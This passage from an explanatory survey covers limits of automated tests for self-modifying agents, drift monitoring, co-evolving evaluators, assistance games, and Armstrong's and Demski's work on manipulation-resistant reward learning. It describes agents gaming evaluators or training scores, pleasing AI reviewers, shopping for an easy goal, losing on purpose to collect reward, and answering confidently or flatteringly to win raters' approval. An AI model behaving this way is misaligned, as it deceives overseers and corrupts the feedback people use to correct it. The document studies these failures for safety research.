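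Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from the 1930s, guarantees that a program can contain its own code and run a test on itself. The replacement always reaches an answer because the test always halts. If the test could run forever, the replacement might too, and the argument would fail.

The same result holds for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided some achievable behaviour scores higher than another. For example, if the score measured how well a robot cleans an office, the replacement would clean well if the test rejected it and badly if the test accepted it.

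A test for self-modifications should accept every good change and no bad ones. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since a test can simply accept everything or reject everything. The Gödel machine never accepts a bad change as long as its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones. To prove that a replacement scoring 1 is an improvement, the machine must prove that the current agent scores 0. If the current agent scores 0 because it runs forever, watching it for any finite time can't confirm this, and no proof system can prove it for every agent that runs forever.

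### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the test

A system might only need to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, rather than judge every proposal correctly. Moser and colleagues prove that even letting the search program read the code that generates the list doesn't help it do this.

Their list begins with a replacement that outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 if it doesn't. Every other proposal on the list is a copy of the current agent, which scores 0. If the search program picks the replacement, it has picked one that is no better than the current agent. If it doesn't, the replacement was an improvement, and the search program has missed it by returning nothing or picking a copy.

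Making the test random doesn't help either. Suppose a randomised test accepts each real improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. If the test halts for every possible outcome of its coin flips, there are only finitely many sequences of flips. A deterministic program could work through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it was at least 1/2. That program would be a perfect acceptance test without randomness, which is impossible by the earlier proof.

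Keeping the test secret makes it harder to build a replacement that defeats the test, but such a replacement still exists. Secrecy can also become less effective over time, because an agent that sees which proposals were accepted, or reads a reviewer's comments, can learn to predict the test's decisions without seeing its code.

### What time limits restore

The proof relies on agents having no time limit. In practice, benchmarks have time limits and systems consider a finite number of proposals. Under these conditions, Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by brute force.

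Suppose a score counts only what an agent does in its first 1,000 steps, and the system considers 20 proposals. A search program can run the current agent and all 20 proposals for 1,000 steps each, or 21,000 steps. It also needs a limit on how long it waits for each proposal to appear. The program will find an improvement if any of the 20 scores higher than the current agent, and it will never return a proposal that doesn't score higher.

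The self-defeating replacement no longer works because it would have to run the whole search program inside itself. That takes more than 1,000 steps, so the replacement would run out of time and score 0.

This guarantee applies only to the time-limited score. If the designer cares about what the agent does after step 1,000, that score is a proxy, and the theorem doesn't ensure that the true score improves with it.

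### Accepted changes that do harm

Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents in which every change raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. Take six tasks with a time limit. The true score counts all the tasks an agent eventually gets right, while the bounded score counts only those it gets right in time:

| Agent | Right in time | Right but late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
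|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes one slow correct answer fast and another slow correct answer wrong. The acceptance test can't detect the loss because it already counted slow answers as failures. All three changes pass, and the last agent gets half as many tasks right as the first.

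No agent in this series examines the test or tries to defeat it. The example needs only a test that does not measure something valuable and a series of changes that reduces it. With 200 tasks, the same construction would lead the test to accept 100 changes while the true score fell from 200 to 100.

This kind of harm is limited because any answer that counts as correct and in time also counts as correct, so the true score can never be lower than the bounded score. Once the agent scores 3 on both, any further gain in the bounded score must bring the true score to at least 4. The harm from the cleaning robot's points has no such limit, since the robot can collect more and more dirt while the carpet gets worse. Time limits are therefore a relatively mild proxy, and some users would prefer Agent 3 because they can't wait for late answers.

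A test with a longer time limit would expose the loss. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. This is sensible if the designer knows that time is the factor the test leaves out. A longer limit wouldn't help if the missing factor were, for example, whether other people could understand the agent's code.

### How much a worst-case theorem matters

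The impossibility theorem proves that every automatic test will make a mistake on some proposal. Like the theorem about hackable rewards, it doesn't show that an actual system would ever encounter the bad case. Moser and colleagues say this clearly, and they acknowledge that their basic result is close to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding what programs do. They add the explicit replacement that defeats the test and the extension to searching.

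The theorem has little direct bearing on the Darwin Gödel Machine or hyperagents, because their evaluations have time limits and finite numbers of proposals. Ordinary sampling error is probably a larger problem for them. To save money, both systems first test an agent on a few tasks and run the full evaluation only if it does well enough. An agent that gets 20% of tasks right will fail all of ten randomly chosen tasks about 11% of the time. A system that required at least one success would then skip the full evaluation, which can hide a real improvement even when no self-reference is involved.

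An archive also reduces the harm from mistakenly accepting a worse agent, because that agent's ancestors are still available as parents. The harm is greater in the loop that Moser and colleagues describe, where each accepted agent replaces the previous one.

The proof does identify a real weakness, though, because a proposer can use information about the test. Hyperagents read their own evaluation results before deciding what to change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues withheld the test tasks from them, but acknowledge that this doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score. An agent can do this without containing a copy of the evaluator, just by finding changes that the evaluator tends to reward.

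The theorem also doesn't cover procedures that consult a person, because they aren't programs that always halt. Moser and colleagues regard this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the theorem doesn't show that people would judge correctly, and a person who sees only the benchmark results would approve the same harmful series of changes.

### Measuring distance from the start

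Each change in a long series may look harmless even when the total change is large. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a system with its starting version instead of the previous one. If every cycle moved the system 0.05 further in the same direction, a comparison with the previous version would always show 0.05, while the distance from the start would reach 0.5 after ten cycles.

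In their experiments, a language model called Qwen3-8B answered a question, received feedback on its answer in a new prompt, and tried again for up to 20 cycles. They measured drift by comparing its answers with the original ones in four ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

drift = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

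If these changes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the drift would be about 0.33. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights, and a threshold of 0.44, to match human judgements of drift on a small set of calibration tasks. The process stopped if drift passed the threshold, the answers broke all their constraints, or quality stopped improving, among other conditions.

There were 63 tasks of each kind:

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift |
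|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The model broke none of the constraints on code or mathematics, but it broke those on truthfulness 170 times, and 91 of these involved made-up information. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that making answers more fluent can make the model more likely to invent things.

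These results are weak evidence that monitoring drift helps. Sahoo and colleagues never ran the same process without monitoring, so the drift might have stayed low anyway. They also report inconsistent figures for how often the process settled down, giving 27.5% of tasks in one place and 91.5% in another.

A more basic difficulty is that drift measures any change, including learning. When an agent corrects a false answer, the answer's meaning changes, so drift rises just as it would if the agent replaced a true answer with a false one. The hyperagents that learned to give paper reviews in the right format would also have drifted from their starting point. An open-ended learner should become very different from how it began, so a fixed limit on drift will eventually stop it or require someone to choose a new starting point.

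The starting model also has to be a suitable baseline for measuring drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if its values are bad, a low drift score shows only that the system has kept them.

### Letting the evaluators change

A designer can let the acceptance test improve as well, instead of protecting it from change. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a possible stage at which a system revises how it evolves, including how it evaluates results. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) takes a step toward this by evolving evaluators alongside the agents they judge.

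In one experiment, agents wrote research papers and a panel of AI reviewers decided which to accept. The acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5% as the agents evolved. The papers may have improved, or the agents may have become better at pleasing AI reviewers. The system partly guards against the second possibility. When a new reviewer replaced an old one, the system used machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted as difficult training examples for the new one. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with papers by people and by machines.

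*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for coding. A reviewer agent judges each attempt before the full Polyglot evaluation, and it evolves together with the coding agent. A poor reviewer can misdirect the search for a while, but the benchmark still checks its judgement.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine accepts a new evaluator only if it does well on a held-out dataset of answers assumed to be correct. This dataset serves the same purpose as the fixed evaluator did for hyperagents. The system can use it to correct an evaluator that disagrees with the answers, but if the answers are wrong, the system will favour evaluators that make the same mistakes.

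## Learning the reward from people without steering the answer

The Red Queen Gödel Machine could replace its evaluators, but it checked each new one against answers supplied in advance. Value learning is meant to work without prepared answers or a written reward. The agent starts unsure what people want and treats their behaviour and feedback as evidence.

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, defined value learners as agents that can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, so long as the designer tells them what counts as evidence about it. Such an agent gives each candidate utility function a probability, which it updates as it acts and observes. It judges a possible history by averaging over the candidates:

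score of a history = sum, over utility functions, of (probability of the function given that history) × (utility it assigns to the history)

Suppose the cleaning robot is 70% sure that its owner wants quiet tonight and 30% sure that she wants the floor vacuumed. Vacuuming scores −4 in the first case and 6 in the second, and waiting scores 0 in both. Vacuuming at once has an expected score of 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 = −1. If asking her lowers the score by 0.5 and always reveals what she wants, the robot can ask and then vacuum only if she wants it to, for an expected score of 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.3. The robot has a reason to ask only because it is unsure of its reward.

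The designer no longer writes the reward but still chooses the prior (the candidate rewards and their starting probabilities) and the rule that turns behaviour into evidence. The robot uses both to interpret everything it sees.

### A game in which one player knows the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out two problems with using this method to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are.

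"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game that researchers now call an assistance game. A person knows a parameter θ that determines the reward, and the robot knows only a probability distribution over θ. Both players receive the same reward. The robot therefore always has the same objective, to maximise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns θ.

In their example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the person very slightly prefers staples:

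| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

An expert working alone would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that she cared much more about staples than she does. The person gives up 0.02 to avoid a misunderstanding that would lose 4.1. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The person teaches and the robot learns because they share the outcome, and neither gets a separate reward for doing so.

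The robot also needs to know how reliably people act on their goals. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β (beta) is zero, people choose at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably they choose the best option. Suppose the robot thinks tidying the desk is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less to the desk's owner than leaving it. It then sees her tidy the desk. With a β of 2, it becomes 88% sure that she likes a tidy desk, but with a β of 0.1 it becomes only 52% sure.

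In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot did best when it expected people to be fairly reliable but not perfect, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, while one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many rewards that would lead to the same actions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later found a much faster way to solve these games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and their method also relaxed the assumption that the person is rational.

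### An assistant for building houses

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400. An assistant helps a player build a house in a world based on the game Minecraft, but only the player knows what the finished house should look like. Each correct change to a block earns both of them a point, and each incorrect change takes one away.

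PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, struggled with this game. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses are wrong and lose points, so it learns to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the player's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search for good moves. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both with a simulated player on houses that had not appeared in training:

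| Builders | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Player with the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Player with AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It could learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, the player broke a single block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra row.

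This is good evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems. However, the researchers still supplied a dataset of houses as the prior, and a model of how players behave. Every goal on the list is an arrangement of blocks, so this assistant could never infer that a player wanted the pleasure of building the walls herself.

### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

To learn the model of people's behaviour as well, instead of relying on the designer for it, an assistant would need more than observations of that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. They assume the assistant already knows what the person would do in every situation, so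 further observation can't help.

Suppose the robot knows that its owner always wipes her desk and opens the window before she goes home. Here are two explanations:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for wiping the desk | +1 | −1 |
| Reward for leaving it dirty | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for opening the window | +1 | −1 |
| Reward for leaving it shut | −1 | +1 |
| Planner | Picks the highest reward | Picks the lowest reward |
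| Predicted behaviour | Wipes desk, opens window | Wipes desk, opens window |

The robot should help by wiping the desk if Pair A is correct, and by making a mess if Pair B is correct. If it picks the wrong pair, it scores −1 on the desk every evening instead of +1.

Pair B sounds absurd, but preferring the simpler explanation may not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and the two programs are nearly the same length because Pair B only adds two minus signs to Pair A. One objection is that even a small difference matters. If every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make Pair B about a thousand times less likely. This seems a fair objection to the example, although the choice of programming language also affects which pair is shorter.

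The objection doesn't help against explanations that are simpler than the sensible one. In one, the owner has no goals at all, and the planner is just a list of what she does. In another, she gets a point for doing whatever she does. Both require little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to include anyway. A sensible explanation must also identify her mistakes and their size. For example, psychologists have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what people really want would have to correct for details like these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes sensible explanations relatively complex, but they can't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

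Perhaps the owner likes a clean desk and forgets to shut the window. To conclude that she forgot, the robot needs a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and it can't get that belief from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Asking the owner doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour the robot has to interpret, and people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

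Assistance games avoid this result only because the designer provides the planner. If that planner is wrong, a robot can become very confident in a goal its owner doesn't have.

### Choosing whom to ask

A robot that learns its reward while trying to earn it can influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) identifies conditions under which some agents have an incentive to do this, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such incentive. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses this problem to define two criteria for judging how an agent learns a reward.

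Suppose the robot can ask one of two managers what to do, and will adopt the answer as its goal. It knows that Priya will tell it to empty the bins, an easy job that would earn it a reward of 10, and that Tom will tell it to clean the carpets, which would earn it 2. The robot asks Priya because her answer leads to more reward.

It would do this even at a cost. If Priya's office is further away and the walk costs 1 point under either goal, the best scores available to the robot are as follows:

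| Robot asks | Judged by the bins goal | Judged by the carpets goal | Score the robot counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Tom | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Asking Priya is worse under both goals, but the robot still asks her because 9 is more than 2. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn, on average. The process in this example is riggable because the robot can choose between bins and carpets. If the robot instead thought each manager equally likely to give either answer, it would expect an equal mixture of the two goals whichever manager it asked, so the process would be unriggable. Unriggability resembles the condition that stops a logical inductor from expecting its own prices to move in a particular direction.

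Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises its expected score under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that, for every riggable process, swapping in certain other reward functions would make the agent do so.

### Influence without rigging

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose colour depends on a coin flip. Normally it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins, but before the flip it can press a switch so that it gets the reward if the other side wins instead. The chance of getting the reward function for a white win is 50% whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch and loses on purpose.

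They therefore define a stricter criterion. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward, or at least its probability, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts:

probability of a reward given the history = sum, over possible worlds, of (probability of that reward in that world) × (probability of that world given the history)

If Priya and Tom always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact about the goal, and the process is uninfluenceable. If they may disagree, with all four combinations of answers equally likely, the formula can't hold in the world where Priya would say bins and Tom would say carpets. Asking Priya makes the robot certain of the bins goal, so the probability of that goal in that world would have to be 1. Asking Tom makes it certain of the carpets goal, so the same probability would have to be 0. The process is therefore influenceable,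 even though the robot can't tell in advance which manager would give the easier job.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and a weaker converse also holds. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every complete history. An agent should therefore behave the same way under either process.

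Under this result, uninfluenceability makes the reward depend on facts, but it may depend on them in a way nobody would want. In the constructed version of the two-manager case, the goal is 1.5 × bins − 0.5 × carpets if both managers would say bins, and half of each if they would disagree. After Priya says "bins", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the bins goal alone, as before. But in the first case the robot's true goal includes keeping the carpets dirty, which neither manager asked for. The theorem also covers the chess player, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which its best strategy is still to press the switch and lose.

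### An experiment with two parents

To make any learning process uninfluenceable, Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing it on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. In their analogy, an agent that must maximise whatever reward a person will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. But if it must maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering.

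The researchers tested this idea in a grid of 12 squares, where an agent plays a child choosing a career. Collecting money earns 10 if the child's goal is to be a banker, and collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if the goal is to be a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. A standard agent adopts the first answer it gets from a parent, and the father is closer than the mother. If it asks neither, it splits its goal equally between the two careers. A counterfactual agent uses the answer its mother would give, which the researchers also treat as the correct goal.

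| What the agent believes at the start | Standard agent's best plan | Score it expects | Its score on the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Ask mother, take money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Ask nobody, take money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Ask father, do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
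| Both will give the same answer, banker or doctor | Ask father, do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knows, because only the conversation can change its goal. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would leave it with a goal worth less. The experiment mainly illustrates the definitions, since the grid is tiny and the researchers decided whose answer was correct.

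### Learning the wrong thing honestly

These criteria let us judge how a system learns a reward even when we don't know what the reward is. They can show that something is wrong with the robot that shops around for an easy job, even if nobody knows whether the bins or the carpets matter more.

But a process can be impossible to rig and still learn nothing useful. A robot that always tries to keep the lights on, regardless of what anyone tells it, has an uninfluenceable process. So does a robot that follows whatever note Priya wrote last Tuesday, even if she was answering a different question. The criteria rule out steering the evidence, but they don't test whether it is evidence of the right thing. They also don't distinguish between an unriggable learner that finds out what its owner wants in a day and one that never does.

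The test also depends on the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the robot flatters Priya whenever it speaks to her and wrongly believes that this doesn't affect her answers. Its process may count as unriggable even though it changes what she says. The robot has no incentive to manipulate her, which is an improvement, but the test can't detect the accidental influence. An assistance game has the same limitation because it fixes θ before the first move. The robot can't influence θ in the model, even if real people's opinions change.

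The most serious drawback of an uninfluenceable learning process is that it is hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". An open-ended learner will meet cases they didn't foresee, and letting people revise the rule for those cases gives the learner something to manipulate. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and easier to change.

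### Are preferences the right target?

All these methods assume that people have preferences for the agent to discover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. It objects to four common ideas: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents must maximise expected utility, that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

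Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values have no common scale. Suppose the owner can't choose between an office with more privacy and one with better security. If she valued them equally, a £10 discount on one would settle her choice. If she still can't choose after the discount, assigning a single number to each office can't represent her preferences. Those preferences violate completeness, one of the axioms that Bowling and colleagues need for a reward to exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest instead using several numbers for each option, or a ranking that leaves some options uncompared.

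They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and across contexts. So it is unclear what it means to satisfy someone's preferences after they change their mind. They propose instead aligning each system with standards appropriate to its role, such as being a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards.

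Other work takes up parts of this criticism. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, repeats the point that most widely deployed systems rely on an assumed link between preferences and values. London and Mohseni (2025) report that, in their models, agents that refine their own values systematically do better than naive maximisers of expected utility, and that this refinement tends to benefit everyone involved in bargaining. This suggests that changes in a person's preferences are not always noise that a value learner should filter out.

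A defender of assistance games can reply that θ can be more than a simple list of likes. Laidlaw and colleagues allow it to be any information that encodes the shared goal, such as a set of tests that a program should pass, so it could include the context or a rule about how a good assistant behaves. This is a good answer to the complaint about context, but not to the one about incomparable values, because a reward still ranks every pair of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Building a Minecraft house is probably one of these tasks.

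Another reply is that role-based standards bring back the same problems. Somebody has to infer from people's words and actions what they think a good assistant should do, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to that inference too. The people affected may never agree, and an agent involved in the negotiations could try to steer the others towards standards that are easy to meet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they are offering a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one claim.

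If people construct their preferences, uninfluenceability may sometimes be the wrong requirement. Suppose the robot invents a new way to arrange the office and asks its owner what she thinks. She has no opinion yet, and the one she forms will depend partly on how the robot explains the idea. An uninfluenceable process would have no earlier opinion to discover. The designer could tell the robot to use the opinion she would have formed after a fair explanation, but would then have to define what counts as fair.

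## Learning when no feedback is fully trusted: Demski's proposal

Armstrong and colleagues protect a learning process from manipulation by having its designers settle in advance what counts as evidence. Abram Demski, whose defence of radical probabilism was discussed earlier, wants a system that can also learn what counts as evidence. His *Learning Normativity* (2020) describes a learner that takes in labels, rules, examples and advice without treating any of them as final. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in roughly the sense of "should".

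His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from people who make mistakes, and they somehow avoid copying most of those mistakes. Native speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is correct, but they can't state all the rules they follow. Grammar books give rules that hold in typical cases. Nearly everyone learns correct English even though no speaker, rulebook or collection of texts defines it.

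A learner can even become better than its teachers. People recognise correct usage more reliably than they produce it, so they can catch their own errors and improve. Demski thinks that if a system learned from texts full of errors but came to write better than any human, we could tell from its immaculate spelling and clearer arguments.

### Two premises

Researchers often judge their results against a gold standard, a measure they treat as true for the purposes of a study. Demski makes two assumptions that rule this out.

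One is that no type of feedback is fully reliable. Teachers make mistakes, dictionaries contain misprints and reward signals can be corrupt.

No level of learning has a perfect loss function. A designer who can't write down what people value can have the system learn it, but must then write a rule for scoring how well the system learns values. If that rule is flawed too, the system could learn how to learn values, which requires another rule. Demski thinks each added level of learning gains something, but the new rule could also be flawed.

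Demski accepts that Bayesian updating can work with unreliable feedback, provided the prior correctly describes how the feedback relates to the truth. The system could learn most of that prior from people, but people don't fully endorse their own reactions.

### What the learner must be able to do

The simplest requirement is that people can give uncertain feedback. Jeffrey's rule lets a rater say that a photo is 90% likely to show a cat, but the rater must choose the system's final probability. Suppose two raters independently think the photo raises the odds of a cat ninefold. If the system starts at 50% and both raters tell it to move to 90%, the second rater's opinion changes nothing. With virtual evidence, each rater reports only the strength of the evidence, 9 to 1, and the system moves from 50% to 90% and then to about 99%. Contrary evidence can still lower the probability.

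The system must also be able to reinterpret feedback. It might discover that a rater is less careful just before lunch, or that people who call an idea "weird" can mean either unusual or bad. If the system stops dividing food into fruit and vegetables, it should keep what it learned from labels that used those words.

Learning at all levels lets people correct more than a system's answers. A user might say that an answer is too long, that the system scores short answers too highly, or that it shouldn't infer her tastes from what she says when she is tired. The first remark corrects an answer, the second corrects how the system scores answers, and the third corrects how it learns to score them. People can comment on only a few levels, so the system must apply what it learns at one level to others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at almost all of them.

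Demski also wants people to give feedback on how the system reasons. Suppose the cleaning robot correctly reports that the floor is clean. It may have inspected the floor or predicted that its owner would approve of the report. Either way, it gets the same mark for a correct answer. In a comment on *Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that marking only answers can even favour the second kind of reasoning, because a system that takes "good" to mean "whatever the raters approve" predicts their approval perfectly. People could object to that reasoning directly if they could see it, but that would require much better tools for inspecting AI systems.

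Ordinary Bayesian learning makes poor use of such an objection. Suppose a system has four hypotheses about what people want, two of which involve flattering the rater:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | After a person rules out Flattery A |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery A | 40% | 0% |
| Flattery B | 30% | 50% |
| Honest A | 20% | 33% |
| Honest B | 10% | 17% |

The system has spread the lost 40% over the remaining hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities, so Flattery B has become more probable. Demski wants the system to work out what was wrong with Flattery A and lower the probability of similar hypotheses. A separate supervising component could learn to do this, but it might reason badly too. He therefore requires that people can give feedback on the whole process, including the part that handles feedback.

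### A rater who likes confidence

Suppose a rater marks 1,000 of a system's answers as good or bad. She tries to reward correct answers but is swayed by a confident tone. With made-up figures, she marks these shares of answers as good:

| Tone | Correct answers marked good | Wrong answers marked good |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 80% |
| Hedged | 40% | 10% |

A fixed-loss learner predicts her marks and gives the answer most likely to get a good one. If an answer is 60% likely to be correct, stating it confidently has a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% chance of a good mark, and hedging has a 28% chance. So the learner learns to state every answer confidently. It would even choose a confident answer that was certain to be wrong, with an 80% chance of a good mark, over a hedged answer that was certain to be right, with a 40% chance.

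A colleague then notices the pattern, and the rater writes a note to ask the system to disregard her preference for confidence. The note has no effect on the fixed-loss learner, because its loss depends only on marks. Its designer could make the correction from outside the learner, either by deleting the old marks, which would also discard whatever was right in them, or by writing a new loss.

The learner Demski wants would use the note to reread the old marks. Suppose it had assumed that the rater approved 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones regardless of tone, and now adopts the figures in the table above. If each answer was 50% likely to be correct before she marked it, the learner's conclusions change as follows:

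| Old mark | Chance the answer is correct, first reading | Chance after the note |
|---|---|---|
| Good, confident | 90% | 53% |
| Good, hedged | 90% | 80% |
| Bad, confident | 10% | 33% |
| Bad, hedged | 10% | 40% |

The learner now gives almost no weight to her approval of a confident answer, but her approval of a hedged one is still useful. The learner also treats the note as fallible, so it could reinterpret the marks again if it later found that she had misjudged her own habits.

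An ordinary Bayesian program could do the same if its designer had included both readings of the marks. Demski's proposal would matter most when nobody had thought of the right reading beforehand. The learner needs some way to estimate the rater's habits, such as a set of answers that experts have checked. Those experts may be biased too.

### Who judges the judge?

If experts check the rater, somebody must check the experts, and so on without end. A designer can stop at some level and treat it as the foundation, but then mistakes at that level can't be corrected. In *Normativity* (2020), Demski argues that facts about what people do or say can't serve as the foundation either, because someone can always ask whether people should have behaved that way.

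Demski hopes to replace the endless series of judges with a single system that also oversees itself, and he explains this goal with an analogy to infinite numbers. Another judge can stand after an infinite line of judges, just as the ordinal number ω is followed by ω + 1. But the extra judge doesn't change the number of judges, since ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀. Demski wants oversight to work like this count, so that another judge adds nothing. The analogy doesn't show that such a system exists.

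Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman examined his suggestions in a review that Jérémy (2021) wrote for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They found a difficulty with each way of stopping the regress:

- The system could learn what people mean by their feedback. But it would learn this from more feedback, which it can't fully trust either.
- One learner could share its lessons across all levels. But something must judge how it applies them, and this works only if higher levels eventually stop adding important information.
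- A system could accept feedback about itself. But the result would depend heavily on its starting beliefs, and two such systems might settle on different norms.

The reviewers add that a research agenda doesn't have to solve the problems it lists, which is fair.

A reader of *Normativity* raised the more basic problem that a system able to revise everything about itself is limited only by physics, not by any standard of rationality. Demski answered by comparing his proposal to a programmable computer, which has fixed hardware but can run a vast range of programs. He wants a learner with a fixed mechanism that can adopt almost any way of choosing between hypotheses. His proposal still has fixed standards, but he tries to make them so permissive that a mistake in them does little harm.

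People would also need to know when they had taught such a system enough. Demski suggests stopping once its remaining uncertainty about human values matches their own. He admits that defining a match would require a definition of human values, which nobody has.

### Recursive quantilizers

Demski tried to turn his requirements into a design, starting from a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks one at random from, say, the best 10% instead of always taking the top one. It draws its options from a "safe distribution", a way of sampling that rarely produces a disaster. If one option in 1,000 is disastrous, the chance of picking a disaster is at most 0.001 / 0.1 = 1%, even if the ranking puts every disastrous option in the top 10%.

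In the version he gives in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), the options are question-answering systems that can also judge one another:

1. People provide a safe distribution of such systems and a rule for scoring them, based on all the feedback so far.
2. A quantilizer draws systems from the distribution and selects from those with the best scores.
3. It takes two of the selected systems, asks one for a better scoring rule and asks the other for a better safe distribution.
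4. It selects again using their answers, and repeats the process until another round makes no difference.

The first scoring rule might use the rater's marks as given, while later rules could correct for her preference for confident answers. Demski wants later systems to be able to reinterpret any feedback without ignoring people altogether. Ideally, the whole process would restart whenever people gave new feedback, so that a system that had begun ignoring people couldn't filter it out. In practice, this would take far too much computation. A version that continued from its current state would need less, but it could come to assign very high probability to its trainers being mistaken.

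This design fixes two faults in an earlier version from *Learning Normativity*. There, people had to decide once and for all how each piece of feedback would change the system, so the feedback couldn't be reinterpreted. A harmful system in the starting population could also choose successors with subtle bugs and then disappear before the final population, so feedback against it would have no effect.

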